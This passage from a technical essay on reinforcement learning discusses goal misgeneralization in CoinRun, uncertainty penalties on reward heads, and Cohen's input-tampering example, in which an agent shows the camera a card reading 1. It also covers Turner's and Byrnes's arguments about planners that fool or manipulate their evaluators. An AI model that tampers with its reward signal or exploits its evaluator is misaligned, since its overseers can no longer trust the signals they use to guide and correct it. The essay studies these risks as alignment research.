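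Real networks may not differ enough for this to work. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, which suggests that ensemble members differing only in seed would share the error. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. When the agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

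These agents had no reward head, but Langosco and colleagues examined their value head. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

Better data was the most effective remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

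More varied data can, however, make wrong labels more harmful, because it gives the agent more ways to stay within the data. Negating the rewards lowered ATAC's score by 14 points on walker2d medium but by 43 on the more varied medium-replay dataset. A designer who diversifies the data to separate the coin from the wall therefore has to be more careful about the labels.

### When no recording can separate the goal from the signal

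If an agent may have learned to go where a coin usually sits rather than to the coin itself, a designer can test this by moving the coin. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an ambiguity that no further observation can resolve. If people send a high reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

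In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the set-up with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two goals, a high number on the box and a high number at the camera. If the agent holds up a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it achieves the second goal even when the box displays a low number.

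An ensemble of reward heads does not help here, because the heads are trained on the camera's readings and will predict them correctly if trained well. Suppose the box shows 0.6, useful work would raise it to 0.7, and the card would make the camera read 1. The heads would all predict a higher reward for the card. If the reward set contained both the camera's reading and the box's number, the worst case would be 0.6 for the card and 0.7 for the useful work, so an agent that maximized the worst case would do the work. But the designer would have to add the box's number to the set as the intended goal, because training on recorded rewards does not push the heads to represent it.

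Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including risk aversion, imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, and raise concerns about all of them. Their argument applies to agents that can interfere with how they receive reward. The simulated robots in most experiments on pessimism cannot do this.

### Pessimism in training and pessimism when acting

Suppose a new kind of tile appears after training, and an ensemble of reward heads disagrees about it so strongly that its penalised reward is negative. An agent that searches at every move, such as MuZero or TD-MPC, can avoid the tile immediately. The disagreement would not affect a trained Dreamer agent, because its actor chooses actions without using the reward heads. A penalty applied during training changes the actor's behaviour only in the imagined situations it was trained on, and in others similar enough for the network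 to generalise.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an actor can act against the estimates of the value head that trained it. They made the end wall of a CoinRun level permeable. The value head gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there or come back. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the value head had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. The team points out that such a mismatch could cause failures even if the value head were correct.

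These agents learned from real experience and had no world model, so the result shows that a similar mismatch is possible in Dreamer but not how common it would be. Still, that possibility means a designer can't infer what a trained actor will do in a new situation by reading pessimistic reward and value heads.

Applying the penalty at each decision is risky because every new search is another chance to find an error in the heads, and because a penalty on predicted rewards alone leaves out the terminal value. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the actor choose and checking its choices against the heads, as UNISafe does with disagreement about the dynamics.

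### The dispute over optimising against an evaluator

In the 2022 post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticises designs in which an agent searches for the plan that an evaluator grades highest. Such a search favours plans that mislead the evaluator, for example by manipulating a simulated human judge. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner doubts that anyone will find a grading rule that withstands a search of that size. MuZero and TD-MPC fit his description when they act, with their reward and value heads as the evaluator, and Dreamer fits it during training.

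With an uncertainty penalty, the planner still searches for high scores, but the score is now $\hat r-\lambda u$. It can find high scores where the uncertainty estimate $u$ is too low as well as where the predicted reward $\hat r$ is too high. Dreamer's imagined rollouts can contain plans with too low a $u$, because disagreement can fall while the error grows.

A valid lower bound would answer the objection, because it holds however widely the agent searches. The result for the MOReL variant comes close, but the method gives the lowest possible grade to everything outside the data, so the agent can do little except recombine what it has seen. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks, where the useful plans are new and a safe bound on them would be too low to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

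One commenter on the post argued that AI systems will need the benefits of planning, so researchers have to find a safe way to get them. Turner answered that he has no objection to planning as such. His running example is an agent meant to make diamonds. If the agent wants a high grade for diamonds, a plan that fools the grader is a success, whereas an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgement.

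Critics replied that any useful agent must compare its options somehow, and that this comparison can also be wrong. An agent whose values mistakenly include a worthless look-alike of diamond will make look-alikes and see no mistake to correct. This is the same as the coin problem, and doing without a separate evaluator does not solve it.

The experiments so far support a weaker claim than Turner's. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, hard search against a learned reward ruined performance on drawer opening but improved it on window opening. Optimising against an imperfect evaluator can evidently be worthwhile, at least in small tasks, although the designer may not know in advance which tasks will benefit.

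Steven Byrnes had earlier proposed an evaluator that would be harder to mislead. His 2020 post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* imagines an AI, modelled loosely on the brain, that assembles each plan from many familiar pieces. Each piece has its own reward prediction, learned in earlier situations. If the pieces of a plan predict 8, 6 and $-3$, the mean is about 3.7 and the plan looks attractive. Byrnes suggests using the minimum, $-3$, so that one low prediction is enough to reject a plan. If every plan is rejected, the AI does nothing, or it could stop and let people decide.

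These predictions come from different situations, so they may share fewer errors than reward heads trained on the same labels. Suppose a bad plan has an independent 1 in 10 chance of passing each of five vetoes. Then 1 bad plan in 100,000 would pass all five, but a search through a million bad plans would still find about ten. A veto also requires a negative prediction from some piece. In the coin example, nothing in training made it bad to leave a coin behind, so no piece would veto running past it.

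Byrnes calls the proposal vague and incomplete. A designer would have to set the threshold for a veto, and a badly chosen one would either paralyse the AI or make it ignore important warnings. The AI would also need to start with broadly suitable values, and Byrnes doesn't explain how to instil them. In an appendix, he speculates that learning from a single reward makes the predictions attached to different pieces of a plan more alike when those pieces occur together. If so, a veto could fade when plans containing the objectionable piece kept earning reward. In reply to a comment, he also accepts that freezing whenever every option looks bad would eventually be a poor strategy.

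### Agents without a reward head

An agent without a reward head can still have an objective. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the correct reward, and the agents still learned to pursue something else. A comment on *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a trained policy can carry an objective implicitly in its weights. Its example is a learner that looks for cheese in the old place about five times before switching to a new one, as if weighing evidence about where the cheese is. Such a policy has no reward output from which a designer could subtract a penalty.

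A separate reward head may prevent some mistakes. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, including the half it couldn't use. Picking up a key earned no reward in training, so a reward head trained on the same experience should predict none. A planner that used those predictions to look far enough ahead would gain nothing by collecting the spare keys. With a short horizon, the planner would depend on the value head, which could overrate keys as the policy did.

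The designer can also test the head before the agent acts on its predictions. If the head predicted 0.01 for a coin halfway along a level, the designer could correct the error with new labelled examples, but someone would have to think of moving the coin to find the error.

A policy trained by imitation has no reward prediction for a planner to exploit, which is sometimes enough to make it the better choice. In Li and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, imitation succeeded at picking objects from a bin 72 per cent of the time, and ATAC trained on the true rewards 41 per cent. ATAC did better at inserting a peg, succeeding 82 per cent of the time compared with 58 per cent for imitation.
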